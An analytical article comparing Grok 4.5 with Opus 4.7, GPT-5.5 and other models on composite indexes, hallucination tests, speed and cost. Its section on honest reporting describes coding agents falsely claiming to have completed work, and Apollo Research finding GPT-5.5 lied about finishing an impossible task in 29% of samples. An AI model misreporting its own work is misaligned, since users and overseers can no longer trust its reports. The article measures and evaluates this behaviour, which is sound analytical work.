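The comparison is unfair to GPT-5.5, which ran at medium effort while Grok 4.5 ran at its highest setting. On the same leaderboard, Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 scores 115 points higher at max effort than at high, two steps below, and Fable 5.2 scores 105 points higher. If GPT-5.5 gained about as much from medium to xhigh, also two steps, Grok 4.5 would still lead by around 170 points. That is a guess based on another company's models, but GPT-5.5 would have to gain more than twice as much as they did to catch up.

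The choice of judges doesn't seem to explain the lead either. Artificial Analysis uses panels of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to limit any preference a model has for work from its own family. The panels include no Grok model, so any remaining favoritism should help Opus and GPT models more than Grok 4.5.

Harvey LAB-AA would be a useful check on Grok 4.5's legal work. The legal software company Harvey wrote its 120 private tasks, which come from 24 areas of legal practice. In the current version, a document gets no credit if it contains a serious invented claim, even if it meets every other criterion. Artificial Analysis announced the test the day before Grok 4.5's release and did not include it in the model's launch results.

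## Overall rankings from Artificial Analysis and Vals AI

Grok 4.5 scored 54 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index when it came out, which put it fourth. In October, the testing firm Vals AI ranked it 37th of 45 models on its composite index. The competing models and the tests both changed between the two rankings, so the results conflict less than they seem to. Only the Artificial Analysis score can be compared with that of Opus 4.7, which scored 53 or 54 on the same version of the index.

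### How the Intelligence Index worked in July

Version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis introduced on 16 June, was a weighted average of a model's results on nine tests. The three agentic tests described earlier, GDPval-AA, Terminal-Bench and τ³-Banking, made up half of the index.

Most of the others ask for a single answer. Humanity's Last Exam has very hard academic questions, and a language model checks whether each answer matches the official one. GPQA Diamond has multiple-choice science questions with four options. CritPt has research-level physics problems, SciCode asks for scientific programs written step by step, and AA-LCR tests reasoning over long texts. AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge and counts twice, once for correct answers and once for avoiding wrong ones.

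If a model scores *s*<sub>k</sub> on test *k*, which has weight *w*<sub>k</sub>, its index score is

$$I = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

GDPval-AA produces an Elo score instead of a percentage, so it has to be converted first. For a later version of the index, Artificial Analysis gives the conversion for a rating *R* as

$$s = \frac{R - 500}{2000}$$

which turns Grok 4.5's launch rating of 1543 into 52.2%. Assuming the same conversion applied in July, the index can be rebuilt from Grok 4.5's individual scores.

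| Test | Weight | Grok 4.5's score | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | 20% | 52.2% (converted) | 10.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 16% | 81.6% | 13.1 |
| τ³-Banking | 14% | 32.6% | 4.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | 42.7% | 5.1 |
| SciCode | 8% | 55.0% | 4.4 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 8% | 52% | 4.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 6% | 93.1% | 5.6 |
| AA-LCR | 6% | 79.3% | 4.8 |
| CritPt | 6% | 15.4% | 0.9 |
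| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 4% | 46% | 1.8 |

The points add up to 54.8, slightly more than the published 54, probably because of later changes in grading. The GDPval-AA, banking and AA-Omniscience scores date from July, but the others come from the Artificial Analysis page for Grok 4.5 as it stood after the firm revised some of the tests.

In this index, unlike the firm's Coding Agent Index, every model uses the same harness. For Terminal-Bench that harness is Terminus 2, with which Grok 4.5 scored 81.6%, less than 2 points below the score SpaceXAI reported using Grok Build. Grok 4.5 therefore depends much less on its own harness on this test than it seemed to on DeepSWE.

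The four leading models on 8 July were:

| Model | Intelligence Index v4.1 |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 60 |
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 56 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 55 |
| Grok 4.5 (high) | 54 |

In April, Artificial Analysis put the 95% confidence interval of an index score at plus or minus 1 point. If that still held in July, the margin for the gap between two models was about 1.4 points, assuming independent errors. GPT-5.5's one-point lead over Grok 4.5 is within that margin. Opus 4.8's two-point lead is more likely to be real, although the unrounded gap could be anywhere from 1 to 3 points. These margins account only for measurement noise, not for whether the index has the right tests or weights.

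Effort settings affect scores as much as the choice between these models does. GPT-5.5 scored 55 at xhigh effort and 53 at high effort, and Grok 4.5 at its top setting scored between the two.

Most of Opus 4.8's lead must come from the academic and factual tests rather than from office work. Its higher GDPval-AA rating added between 0.6 and 1 point on the index, depending on whether the firm used the June or July rating. Grok 4.5 regained 0.7 points through its 5-point lead on τ³-Banking. According to Artificial Analysis, it also matched or beat Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench. The academic and factual tests matter less to someone choosing a model to write code or prepare spreadsheets.

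### Opus 4.7 on the same version

Artificial Analysis didn't mention Opus 4.7 in its article on Grok 4.5, but two of its rankings narrow down Opus 4.7's score. On 30 June, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) gave Sonnet 5 a score of 53 and placed it fifth, behind Opus 4.7. Eight days later, Grok 4.5 entered the list in fourth place, behind Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.7 therefore scored at least as high as Sonnet 5 and no higher than Grok 4.5, which means 53 or 54 after rounding.

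This reasoning depends on Artificial Analysis keeping older models in its rankings after a successor appears. It must have counted Opus 4.7, because Sonnet 5 ranked fifth and would have ranked fourth with only the other three leaders ahead of it.

LLMBase's *Model Comparison*, a second source from a site that collects other testers' results, supports this result. It lists Opus 4.7 at 55.0 and Grok 4.6 at 60.9. The Grok 4.6 score matches the 61 that Artificial Analysis (2026) published on 12 August, so LLMBase seems to have copied the scores correctly. Artificial Analysis also wrote that Grok 4.6 scored 5 points higher than Grok 4.5, which puts Grok 4.5 at about 56 on the August version. Grok 4.5 therefore led Opus 4.7 by about one point, which is within the 1.4-point margin.

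This is the most direct outside test across many kinds of work of Musk's claim of "roughly comparable" performance, and it supports him. It also avoids two weaknesses of SpaceXAI's own comparisons, because the same firm ran both models and neither used its maker's harness.

The two models are close on individual academic tests too:

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 93.1% | 91.4% |
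| Humanity's Last Exam | 42.7% | 42.3% |
| SciCode | 55.0% | 54.5% |

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a 1.7-point lead is about three questions. The half-point lead on SciCode could come entirely from a change in grading. In September, Artificial Analysis extended the test's time limit so that slow but correct programs would no longer fail. The Grok 4.5 score may include that correction, while the Opus 4.7 score predates it.

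Together these three leads add only about 0.2 points to the index. If Grok 4.5 leads Opus 4.7 by about 70 Elo points on GDPval-AA, as roughly estimated in the previous section, that would add another 0.7. The sum is consistent with a total lead of about one point, but a lead that small could also result from larger differences that cancel out, for example if Opus 4.7 were better at long texts and worse at banking.

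### Why scores from different versions don't compare

Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.7 were tied at 54 in July. Opus 4.7's score of 57.3 at its April release is not comparable with the July scores because it came from version 4.0 of the index, which used different tests and weights.

| Model | v4.0 (to June) | v4.1 (June to August) | v4.1.1 (from August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Not shown | 60 | 62 |
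| Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | Not shown |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | Not shown |
| Grok 4.5 | Not released | 54 | About 56 |
| Opus 4.7 | 57.3 | 53 or 54 | 55.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | Not released | 53 | 55 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53 | 38 | 38 |

The version 4.0 scores for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 come from Artificial Analysis (2026), which reported in May that Opus 4.8 had taken the lead by 1.2 points. The August score for Sonnet 5 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs Claude Sonnet 5*.

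In June, Artificial Analysis made several changes that moved scores in different directions. It replaced a test of customer service at a phone company with τ³-Banking, which is much harder. LLMBase lists Opus 4.7 at 88.6% on the older test, while the best model in July scored 33% on the new one. At a weight of 14%, a drop of that size lowers a model's overall score by almost 8 points. The change of Terminal-Bench version raised scores. Opus 4.7 scored 51.5% on the old "Hard" set, but 78% on version 2.1 in Claude Code. The firm also dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, because the best models' scores had become too similar to tell them apart.

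Grok 4.3 lost 15 points between versions 4.0 and 4.1, three times as many as Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Its gap behind Opus 4.7 grew from 4 points to 15 or 16. It was probably much weaker at agentic work, which counts for more in version 4.1.

This also affects how to read the 16-point improvement from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5. The same gain on version 4.0 would have put Grok 4.5 at 69, far above Opus 4.8's 61.4, and nothing else about the model suggests that it was that much better. SpaceXAI did improve its model a great deal, but mostly on the kind of task that Artificial Analysis had just given more weight.

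Artificial Analysis made a small update to the index on 6 August. Version 4.1.1 corrected τ³-Banking and used a newer model to grade three other tests. Grok 4.5 itself hadn't changed, but its banking score has since risen from 32.6% to 42.1%, which adds 1.3 points to its index score. With the new banking score, the total rebuilt from the table of weights rises from 54.8 to 56.2, in line with the 56 implied by the article on Grok 4.6.

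Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but several of the strongest models seem to have gained more. The rounded scores of Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 also rose by 2 points, while Grok 4.3's did not change. The corrected grading of recoveries on the banking test may explain the larger gains, because stronger agents probably recover more often.

By contrast, Grok 4.6's 5-point gain over Grok 4.5 is a real difference, because both models were scored on the same version of the index. Its GDPval-AA rating of 1753 is 210 points above Grok 4.5's at launch, and that increase accounts for about 2 of the 5 points. Grok 4.6 scored 61, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind Fable 5 and Anthropic's Opus 5, which had 63. SpaceXAI therefore clearly passed Opus 4.7 in August, after tying with it in July.

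By September, Grok 4.5's score had dropped to 39 on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index. Most of the drop came from Terminal-Bench. Grok 4.5 scored 81.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but 10.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which also had a lower weight, so the test's contribution fell from 13 points to one. Artificial Analysis had also removed GPQA Diamond, which had contributed almost 6 points, and added GDP.pdf, a test of reading long professional documents, on which Grok 4.5 scored 19%. Applying the new weights to Grok 4.5's scores gives 39.1, so changes to the index explain the whole drop.

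Version 5.0 followed in October with still harder tests, including FrontierCode 2.0 and a smaller set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis now classes Grok 4.5 as deprecated and lists no results for it on either of these tests, so the model has no score on the current index.

### The Vals Index

Vals AI builds its index around four areas of work. Within each area it averages the tests equally, then combines the areas as

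$$V = \frac{8.0F + 5.6C + 1.2L + 0.5T}{15.3}$$

where *F* is the model's average in finance, *C* in coding, *L* in law and *T* in tax. Finance makes up 52% of the total, coding 37%, law 8% and tax 3%. The weights probably reflect the size of each sector in the economy, since Vals AI's *The Public Standard for Real-World AI Benchmarks* describes a related index as a measure of the impact that language models could have there.

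This is the formula from autumn 2026. Vals AI uses two finance tests, two law tests and one tax test. It also uses three coding tests: Terminal-Bench 4; Vibe Code Bench, which tests building applications; and Code Migration, in which the model moves existing programs to other technology. To save effort, Vals AI counts only 50 of Code Migration's 120 tasks on command-line programs, along with all 10 on COBOL, an old programming language still common in banks. It chose the 50 tasks by computer simulation so that the smaller set would rank models almost exactly as the full set does.

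Vals AI scored Grok 4.5 at 44.72% on this index, with a margin of 1.17 points. In August, Vals AI's *Grok 4.6* reported 71.82% for the next model. A gain of 27 points in five weeks would be extraordinary, and Artificial Analysis measured a gain of only 5 points between the same two models.

The two scores almost certainly come from different versions of the Vals Index, which Vals AI must have made harder after testing Grok 4.6. On 16 November, Anthropic's much newer Fable 5.2 led the index with 71.31%, half a point less than Grok 4.6 had scored in August, when it seems to have ranked only sixth. If the index hadn't changed, Grok 4.6 and the five models ahead of it would all have ranked above Fable 5.2.

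One likely change is the move to Terminal-Bench 4. Each coding test makes up about 12% of the index. If Vals AI previously used version 2.1 with the same weight, and Grok 4.5 did about as well in its runs as in Artificial Analysis', that change alone would have cost the model almost 9 points:

$$0.122 \times (81.6 - 10.6) \approx 8.7$$

That is about a third of the gap between the two scores. Harder finance tests could explain much of the rest, because finance has the largest weight.

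Opus 4.7 can't be placed on the same scale. The closest evidence is from 17 June, when Vals AI's *GLM 5.2 is the new open-weight SOTA on the Vals Index* (2026) put the Chinese model GLM 5.2 fifth, just behind Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 was therefore probably fourth on the Vals Index three weeks before Grok 4.5 came out. That rank isn't comparable with Grok 4.5's 37th place in October, because Opus 4.7 may have been equally far down the list by then. The Vals Index doesn't test Musk's claim or the comparison with GPT-5.5.

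### Why fourth and 37th can both be right

The two rankings differ in large part because they are three months apart. Grok 4.5 held fourth place on the Intelligence Index for only a few days. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported that by 17 July, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 59, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 57 and GPT-5.6 Terra 55. Grok 4.5 still had 54 points but fell to seventh place. Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 passed it within another month.

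Such quick turnover is normal. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, another composite measure, the second-longest stay in first place has lasted little more than three months, according to Epoch AI.

Ranks also exaggerate small differences when many models have similar scores. On 17 July, only two points separated Opus 4.8 in fourth place from Grok 4.5 in seventh. A slightly different set of tests could have reversed their order.

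The two firms also test different abilities. More than half of the Vals Index is finance, which Artificial Analysis covers only as part of broader office tests. Results on Mercor's investment banking tasks suggest that Grok 4.5 may be relatively weak in finance. Factual knowledge made up 12% of the July Intelligence Index, and academic questions in science and other subjects made up 24%. The Vals Index has no separate section for either.

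The difficulty of the tests matters as much as their subject. Grok 4.5 averages 87% on GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench 2.1, so no model can lead it by more than 13 points on average. It averages only 15% on GDP.pdf and Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a newer model could score three or four times as much. Vals AI's autumn index was also hard enough to allow a large gap, and Grok 4.5 trailed the leader by 27 points, compared with 6 on the Intelligence Index in July.

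Grok 4.5's results also vary widely among Vals AI's tests. It ranked second of 35 models on SkillsBench, which the index doesn't include. If the index gave SkillsBench as much weight as finance, Grok 4.5 would rank much higher.

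## Factual accuracy and honest reporting of work done

Grok 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 54% on AA-Omniscience, the factual knowledge test in the July Intelligence Index, and 0.98% on SpaceXAI's own factuality test. A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. Both rates can be right because the tests use different questions and calculate the rate differently.

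### Why the two rates differ

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The researchers tried the questions on models from many leading labs and kept a set that only an expert should be able to answer. The model being tested can't search the web or use other tools. The prompt tells it that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer.

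One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. A second AI model grades the responses. It marks "25" as partly correct because it isn't precise enough, and "28.0" as incorrect. A model that replies that it isn't certain gets "not attempted". If *i* is the number of incorrect answers, *p* the number of partly correct ones and *a* the number of questions not attempted, the hallucination rate is

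$$H = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

This formula excludes correct answers, so the 54% is the share of wrong answers among the questions Grok 4.5 failed to answer correctly, not among all its answers.

SpaceXAI says its test measures how often a model makes unsupported or invented claims in a single response to a request for information. A grader checks the statements against known or retrieved facts. SpaceXAI doesn't give the questions or say how many there are. The results are in the model card's part on search and factuality, but SpaceXAI doesn't say whether the models could search during this test.

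Correct responses almost certainly count in SpaceXAI's denominator, so a model that knows nearly everything it is asked gets a low rate even if it guesses whenever it doesn't know. For example, suppose Grok 4.5 knew or could look up the answers to 98.2% of SpaceXAI's questions and gave wrong answers to 54% of the rest. Its wrong answers would make up

$$0.54 \times 1.8\% \approx 0.97\%$$

of the total, almost exactly the published rate.

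This reconciles Grok 4.5's two scores, but the tests also rank the models differently:

| Model | Hallucination rate, SpaceXAI's test | Hallucination rate, AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 0.98% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.14% | 86% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.35% | 36% |

Opus 4.8 is the worst of the three on SpaceXAI's test and the best on AA-Omniscience. By the same arithmetic, Opus 4.8 would have to lack the answer to about 9% of SpaceXAI's questions, five times as many as Grok 4.5. That seems unlikely, because its accuracy on the much harder AA-Omniscience questions is only about 5 points lower than Grok 4.5's. The difference more likely comes from the setup. Opus 4.8 may have had worse search tools, or it may write longer responses with more statements that could be wrong.

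Response length matters because SpaceXAI doesn't make clear whether 0.98% is a share of responses or of individual statements. If it is a share of responses, fewer than one in 100 contains a false claim. If it is a share of statements, and errors are independent, a response with 20 statements has an 18% chance of containing at least one:

$$1 - (1 - 0.0098)^{20} \approx 0.18$$

Grok 4.5's 0.16-point lead over GPT-5.5 is also tiny. If the rates are shares of responses, SpaceXAI would have needed about 31,000 responses from each model to distinguish that lead from chance. A few hundred would be enough to confirm the gap to Opus 4.8.

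AA-Omniscience is easier to check because Jackson and colleagues published 10% of the questions, chosen so that models score about the same on them as on the full set. The rest are private.

### From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5

The main score on AA-Omniscience, its index, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. Partly correct answers and questions not attempted count as zero. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Grok 4.5 answered 52% of the questions correctly, which leaves 48%. It gave wrong answers to 54% of those, or about 26% of all questions:

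$$0.54 \times 48\% \approx 26\%, \qquad 52 - 26 = 26$$

The result matches the published index score of 26. On the other 22% of questions, Grok 4.5 gave a partly correct answer or none.

Grok 4.3 had an accuracy of 35% and a hallucination rate of only 25%, so it answered about 16% of questions wrong. Per 100 questions, Grok 4.5 gave 17 more correct answers, about 10 more wrong ones, and about 27 fewer partly correct answers or non-answers. The index rose from 18 to 26 because correct answers increased more than wrong ones.

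Some of the increase in the hallucination rate could come from how it is calculated. If Grok 4.5 had learned the answers to 17 questions that Grok 4.3 had declined to answer, and had made no additional mistakes, its rate would still have risen to 34%, because the same 16 errors would be divided by 48 questions instead of 65. The rest of the rise, from 34% to 54%, comes from the 10 additional errors.

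Artificial Analysis noted that larger models commonly know more but are also more confident in their knowledge. Grok 4.5, which is much larger than Grok 4.3, fits this pattern. But a large model can still avoid guessing. Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36%, down from 61% for Opus 4.6, with the same accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.7* (2026). Opus 4.7 attempted 70% of the questions, while Opus 4.6 attempted 82%. Grok 4.20, an earlier Grok model, had the lowest hallucination rate of any model, 17%, on the spring leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*.

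Overconfidence can also make a model with access to search less likely to look up facts it lacks. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that poorly calibrated models may search when they don't need to and fail to search when they do.

### Comparison with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 had both the highest accuracy and the highest hallucination rate. At its highest effort setting, these were 57% and 86%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026). DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* gives almost the same hallucination rate, 85.53%, for the next setting down.

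Artificial Analysis' April article doesn't give Opus 4.7's accuracy, but its index score of 26 and hallucination rate of 36% imply it. If *c* is the share of correct answers, the index divided by 100 is *c* − *H*(1 − *c*), so

$$c = \frac{0.26 + 0.36}{1 + 0.36} \approx 0.46$$

That fits the 46.6% Artificial Analysis measured for Opus 4.8, which it described as slightly more accurate. The figures below for wrong answers and the remainder are calculated from the published scores in the same way.

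| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or no answer | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 47% | 19% | 34% | 36% | 27 |
| Grok 4.5 (high) | 52% | 26% | 22% | 54% | 26 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 26 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 35% | 16% | 49% | 25% | 18 |

Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.7 tie on the index, which supports Musk's description of them as "roughly comparable". With 6,000 questions, the standard error of the index is about 1 point per model, so Opus 4.8's one-point lead is not meaningful. Grok 4.5's 6-point lead over GPT-5.5 is nearly four times the standard error of the gap, so it is almost certainly real.

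Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.7 tie, but Grok 4.5 gives about six more correct answers per 100 questions and about six more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version of the benchmark might subtract only half a point for each wrong answer. Grok 4.5 would then score 39, level with GPT-5.5 and 3 points ahead of Opus 4.7. If the penalty were two points, as might suit someone checking drug doses, Opus 4.7 would score 6, GPT-5.5 would score −17, and Grok 4.5 would score 0, the same as a model that refused every question.

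When Grok 4.5 gave a clearly right or wrong answer, it was right 67% of the time, compared with 70% for Opus 4.7 and 61% for GPT-5.5. The questions test the models near the limit of their knowledge, and these percentages would be much higher on everyday questions, so they don't measure how often the models mislead a typical user.

The questions may slightly favor GPT-5.5, because OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote and filtered them, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording might be easier for a related model. Removing such a bias would put GPT-5.5 even further behind. Grok 4.5 probably gained little from its more recent training data, since fewer than 2% of the questions depend on information first published in 2025.

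The October version has only 3,000 questions. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains that Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so most models' scores fell. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads that version with a score of 54, and another Gemini 4 model has a hallucination rate of 4%. Newer models can therefore avoid guessing far better than any of the three compared here, even on harder questions.

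### FalseClaimBench

A coding agent can also be wrong about its own work. For example, it might report that it fixed both bugs in the median function described earlier when the code still sorts numbers as text. A user who trusts the report may not find the mistake until much later.

SpaceXAI's FalseClaimBench measures how often this happens by comparing the edits, fixes, commands and other work an agent claims to have done with the final state of its workspace. Grok 4.5 scored 84%, Opus 4.8 59% and GLM 5.2 38%. The first card also listed GPT-5.5 at 65%. Neither version of the card includes Opus 4.7.

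If the scores are shares of reports, 16% of Grok 4.5's reports contained something false, compared with 41% of Opus 4.8's. Even with 100 tasks, the 25-point gap would be about four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it, and the test's design is a bigger concern.

SpaceXAI first described the score as measuring whether the agent's report "is honest", then changed this to the percentage of "fully true claims/reports" without changing the scores. An honest report can still be false, for example if the agent doesn't know that a change failed to save. The new wording also leaves unclear whether SpaceXAI grades single claims or whole reports. If it grades whole reports, short ones have an advantage. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being true, a report with two claims has a 96% chance of being fully true, but a report with ten has only an 82% chance. Grok 4.5 could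 therefore lead partly because it writes less.

A stronger agent also has less to misreport, since it finishes more of the work. The final state of a workspace doesn't always show what an agent did. Running tests may leave no files behind, so SpaceXAI would need a record of the agent's commands to catch one that falsely claimed to have run the tests. SpaceXAI doesn't say whether the grader uses such a record.

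To check the result, an outsider would need the tasks with their starting files, the complete record of each run, the agents' final reports and the grading instructions. SpaceXAI would also have to disclose the number of tasks, the harness used for each model and whether Grok 4.5 was trained on similar tasks. Outsiders could then grade a sample of reports by hand and see how often their grades matched SpaceXAI's. Reports on tasks the agent didn't finish would be especially informative, because an accurate report would have to disclose that the work was incomplete.

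Anthropic's own test gives a very different impression of Opus 4.8. DeepLearning.AI's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that when Anthropic asked the model to summarize coding sessions that contained flaws, it pointed out the flaws 96.3% of the time. This doesn't directly contradict the 59%, because summarizing a flawed session is a different task from reporting on one's own work without a prompt to reflect on it. But each company's test makes its own model look good, which is a reason not to rely on either alone.

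The same article provides indirect evidence for the missing comparison to Opus 4.7. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to overlook its own flaws. When training Opus 4.8, Anthropic dropped a part of Opus 4.7's training that it found had contributed to dishonesty. Opus 4.7 would therefore probably score no higher than Opus 4.8 on FalseClaimBench, which would put it at least 25 points behind Grok 4.5. This assumes SpaceXAI's test is sound.

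Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task in the spring, before Grok 4.5 came out. According to *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, the model lied about completing it in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. An impossible task avoids one of the problems with FalseClaimBench, where a stronger agent has fewer reasons to lie because it finishes more of the work. Running Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.7 on the same task would test their honesty much better than comparing the developers' own scores.

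SpaceXAI also reports that Grok 4.5 was dishonest in 0.67% of cases on a modified version of MASK, a test that pressures a model to contradict its own beliefs. The modified grading doesn't count obvious role-playing as lying, which can only lower the rate, and SpaceXAI gives no scores for other models. The result is also weak evidence of how honestly Grok 4.5 reports finished work, because an agent may make false claims about its work without any pressure from the user. AutomationBench-AA's count of guardrail violations doesn't measure this either, since it includes broken rules whether or not the agent admits to them.

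## Speed, token use and cost

Musk said Grok 4.5 was "much faster" than Opus 4.7. In August measurements, it wrote tokens only slightly faster, but it probably finishes tasks much sooner because it uses fewer tokens, which also helps make it cheaper.

### List prices

Developers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes while reasoning and answering. They charge less for cached input, which is text the provider has already processed, such as the earlier part of a long session.

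| Price per million tokens | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $2 | $0.50 in July, $0.30 by August | $6 |
| Opus 4.7 | $5 | $0.50 | $25 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 | $0.50 | $30 |

The input and output prices come from SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.5*. The rivals' cached prices follow from Artificial Analysis' blended prices, which assume seven parts cached input, two parts new input and one part output. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.7* gives a blended price of $3.85, so cached input must cost

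$$\frac{3.85 - 0.2 \times 5 - 0.1 \times 25}{0.7} = 0.50$$

dollars per million tokens. GPT-5.5's blended price of $4.35 gives the same result.

Artificial Analysis listed Grok 4.5's cached input price as $0.50, a 75% discount, on 8 July and as $0.30 on 12 August, the day Grok 4.6 came out. Its earlier provider page, *Grok 4.5 (high) API 제공업체 벤치마킹 및 분석* (in Korean), gives a blended price of $1.21, which works out to a cached input price of $0.30, so the lower price was already in effect before Grok 4.6's release. SpaceXAI probably cut the price within a month of launch, though Artificial Analysis may have had the wrong figure at first.

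Grok 4.5's prices double when the input exceeds 200,000 tokens, according to Artificial Analysis. If both the input and output rates double, they rise to $4 and $12, still less than its rivals' standard prices. Cursor also sells a fast variant at $4 for input and $18 for output, but doesn't say in its launch post how much faster the variant is.

List prices are a poor guide to the cost of a task because models need different numbers of tokens. For example, OpenAI charged twice as much per token for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5.4, but Artificial Analysis found that the new model used about 40% fewer tokens, so running the firm's Intelligence Index cost only about 20% more. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so a million tokens can hold more text for one model than for another. The research firm SemiAnalysis argues that cost per task is the measure that matters.

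### Generation speed and waiting time

SpaceXAI says Grok 4.5 generates 80 tokens per second. Handy AI reported an independent measurement of about 90 at launch, but Artificial Analysis measured 59.5 in August through SpaceXAI's API. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.7 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort) Benchmarks y análisis* (in Spanish) gives 50.6 tokens per second for Opus 4.7 at max effort through Anthropic's API.

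That makes Grok 4.5 about 18% faster, which is hard to call "much faster". Customers who used Opus 4.7 through Google got 66.0 tokens per second, more than Grok 4.5 delivered. If Grok 4.5 generated 80 or 90 tokens per second at launch, and Opus 4.7 was no faster in July than in August, Musk's description was reasonable at the time.

Grok 4.5's speed has since varied. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.5 (high) vs. Nex-N2-Pro* lists 58 tokens per second, and the firm's *Grok 4.5 (High) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析* (in Japanese) lists 67. Its most recent figures seem to be 73 for Grok 4.5, 84 for Opus 4.7 and 86 for GPT-5.5, which would make Grok 4.5 the slowest of the three. These figures are weak evidence of the models' speeds in July, though, because many customers have probably moved to newer models since then, leaving more computing capacity for those who still use the old ones.

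A user also has to wait while the model reasons before it starts to answer. Artificial Analysis estimates the total time for a 500-token answer as

$$T = t + \frac{500}{v}$$

where *t* is the time to the first token of the answer and *v* is the speed in tokens per second. In August, Grok 4.5 took 11.8 seconds to start and Opus 4.7 took 18.4. The totals are

$$11.8 + \frac{500}{59.5} \approx 20.2 \quad \text{and} \quad 18.4 + \frac{500}{50.6} \approx 28.3$$

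seconds. Grok 4.5 finished about 8 seconds sooner, mostly because it started sooner.

Grok 4.5 kept this advantage in the later measurements, even though it seems to have written more slowly than its rivals in them. According to Artificial Analysis, it started to answer after 5.3 seconds, compared with 12.0 for Opus 4.7 and 39.1 for GPT-5.5 at xhigh. At the later speeds, a 500-token answer takes about 12 seconds from Grok 4.5, 18 from Opus 4.7 and 45 from GPT-5.5 at xhigh. At medium effort, GPT-5.5 started after 5.7 seconds and would also need about 12 in total. The longer wait at xhigh is mostly due to extra reasoning.

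### SpaceXAI's token count

SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.5 wrote an average of 15,954 output tokens per SWE-Bench Pro task, while Opus 4.8 at max effort wrote 67,020, or 4.2 times as many. At list prices, the output costs

$$15{,}954 \times \frac{\$6}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx \$0.10 \quad \text{and} \quad 67{,}020 \times \frac{\$25}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx \$1.68$$

per task. Opus 4.8's output therefore costs 17.5 times as much. Opus 4.8 also solved slightly more of the tasks, but dividing by the resolve rates hardly changes the picture. The output cost per solved task is about $0.15 for Grok 4.5 and $2.42 for Opus 4.8.

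Using fewer tokens also saves time. At 80 tokens per second, Grok 4.5 would take a little over 3 minutes to write its output, and Opus 4.8 would take 14 minutes.

SpaceXAI didn't publish a token count for Opus 4.7. At $25 per million output tokens, Opus 4.7 would have to use about 3,800 tokens per task to match Grok 4.5's output cost. That is less than a quarter of what Grok 4.5 used, and very unlikely at max effort. But the 4.2-fold difference may not be typical, because SpaceXAI's broader claim is only that Grok 4.5 is about twice as token-efficient as comparable models.

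The calculation also leaves out input tokens, which can cost more than the output in an agentic task. At every step, the harness sends the model the record of the session so far. Suppose the record starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 at each of 50 steps. The model then reads 1.725 million tokens in total, although only 59,000 of them are new. If the provider caches the rest, the input costs about $0.95 at Grok 4.5's July prices and $1.13 at Opus 4.7's. (Some providers also charge for storing text in the cache.)

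The difference is small because cached input cost $0.50 per million tokens for both models in July. If each also wrote 16,000 output tokens, the task would cost about $1.05 with Grok 4.5 and $1.53 with Opus 4.7, a saving of 31%. The list prices for new input and output differ by a much larger percentage. Grok 4.5 would save more if it used fewer tokens or took fewer steps. SpaceXAI says the model needs fewer than half as many steps as comparable models.

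### Cost and time per task in outside tests

Artificial Analysis measured token use and cost on the Coding Agent Index, where Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5 scored about the same in July. The token counts include input tokens.

| Model and harness | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 1.9 million | $2.49 | $1.31 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh), Codex | 6.2 million | $5.07 | $0.82 |

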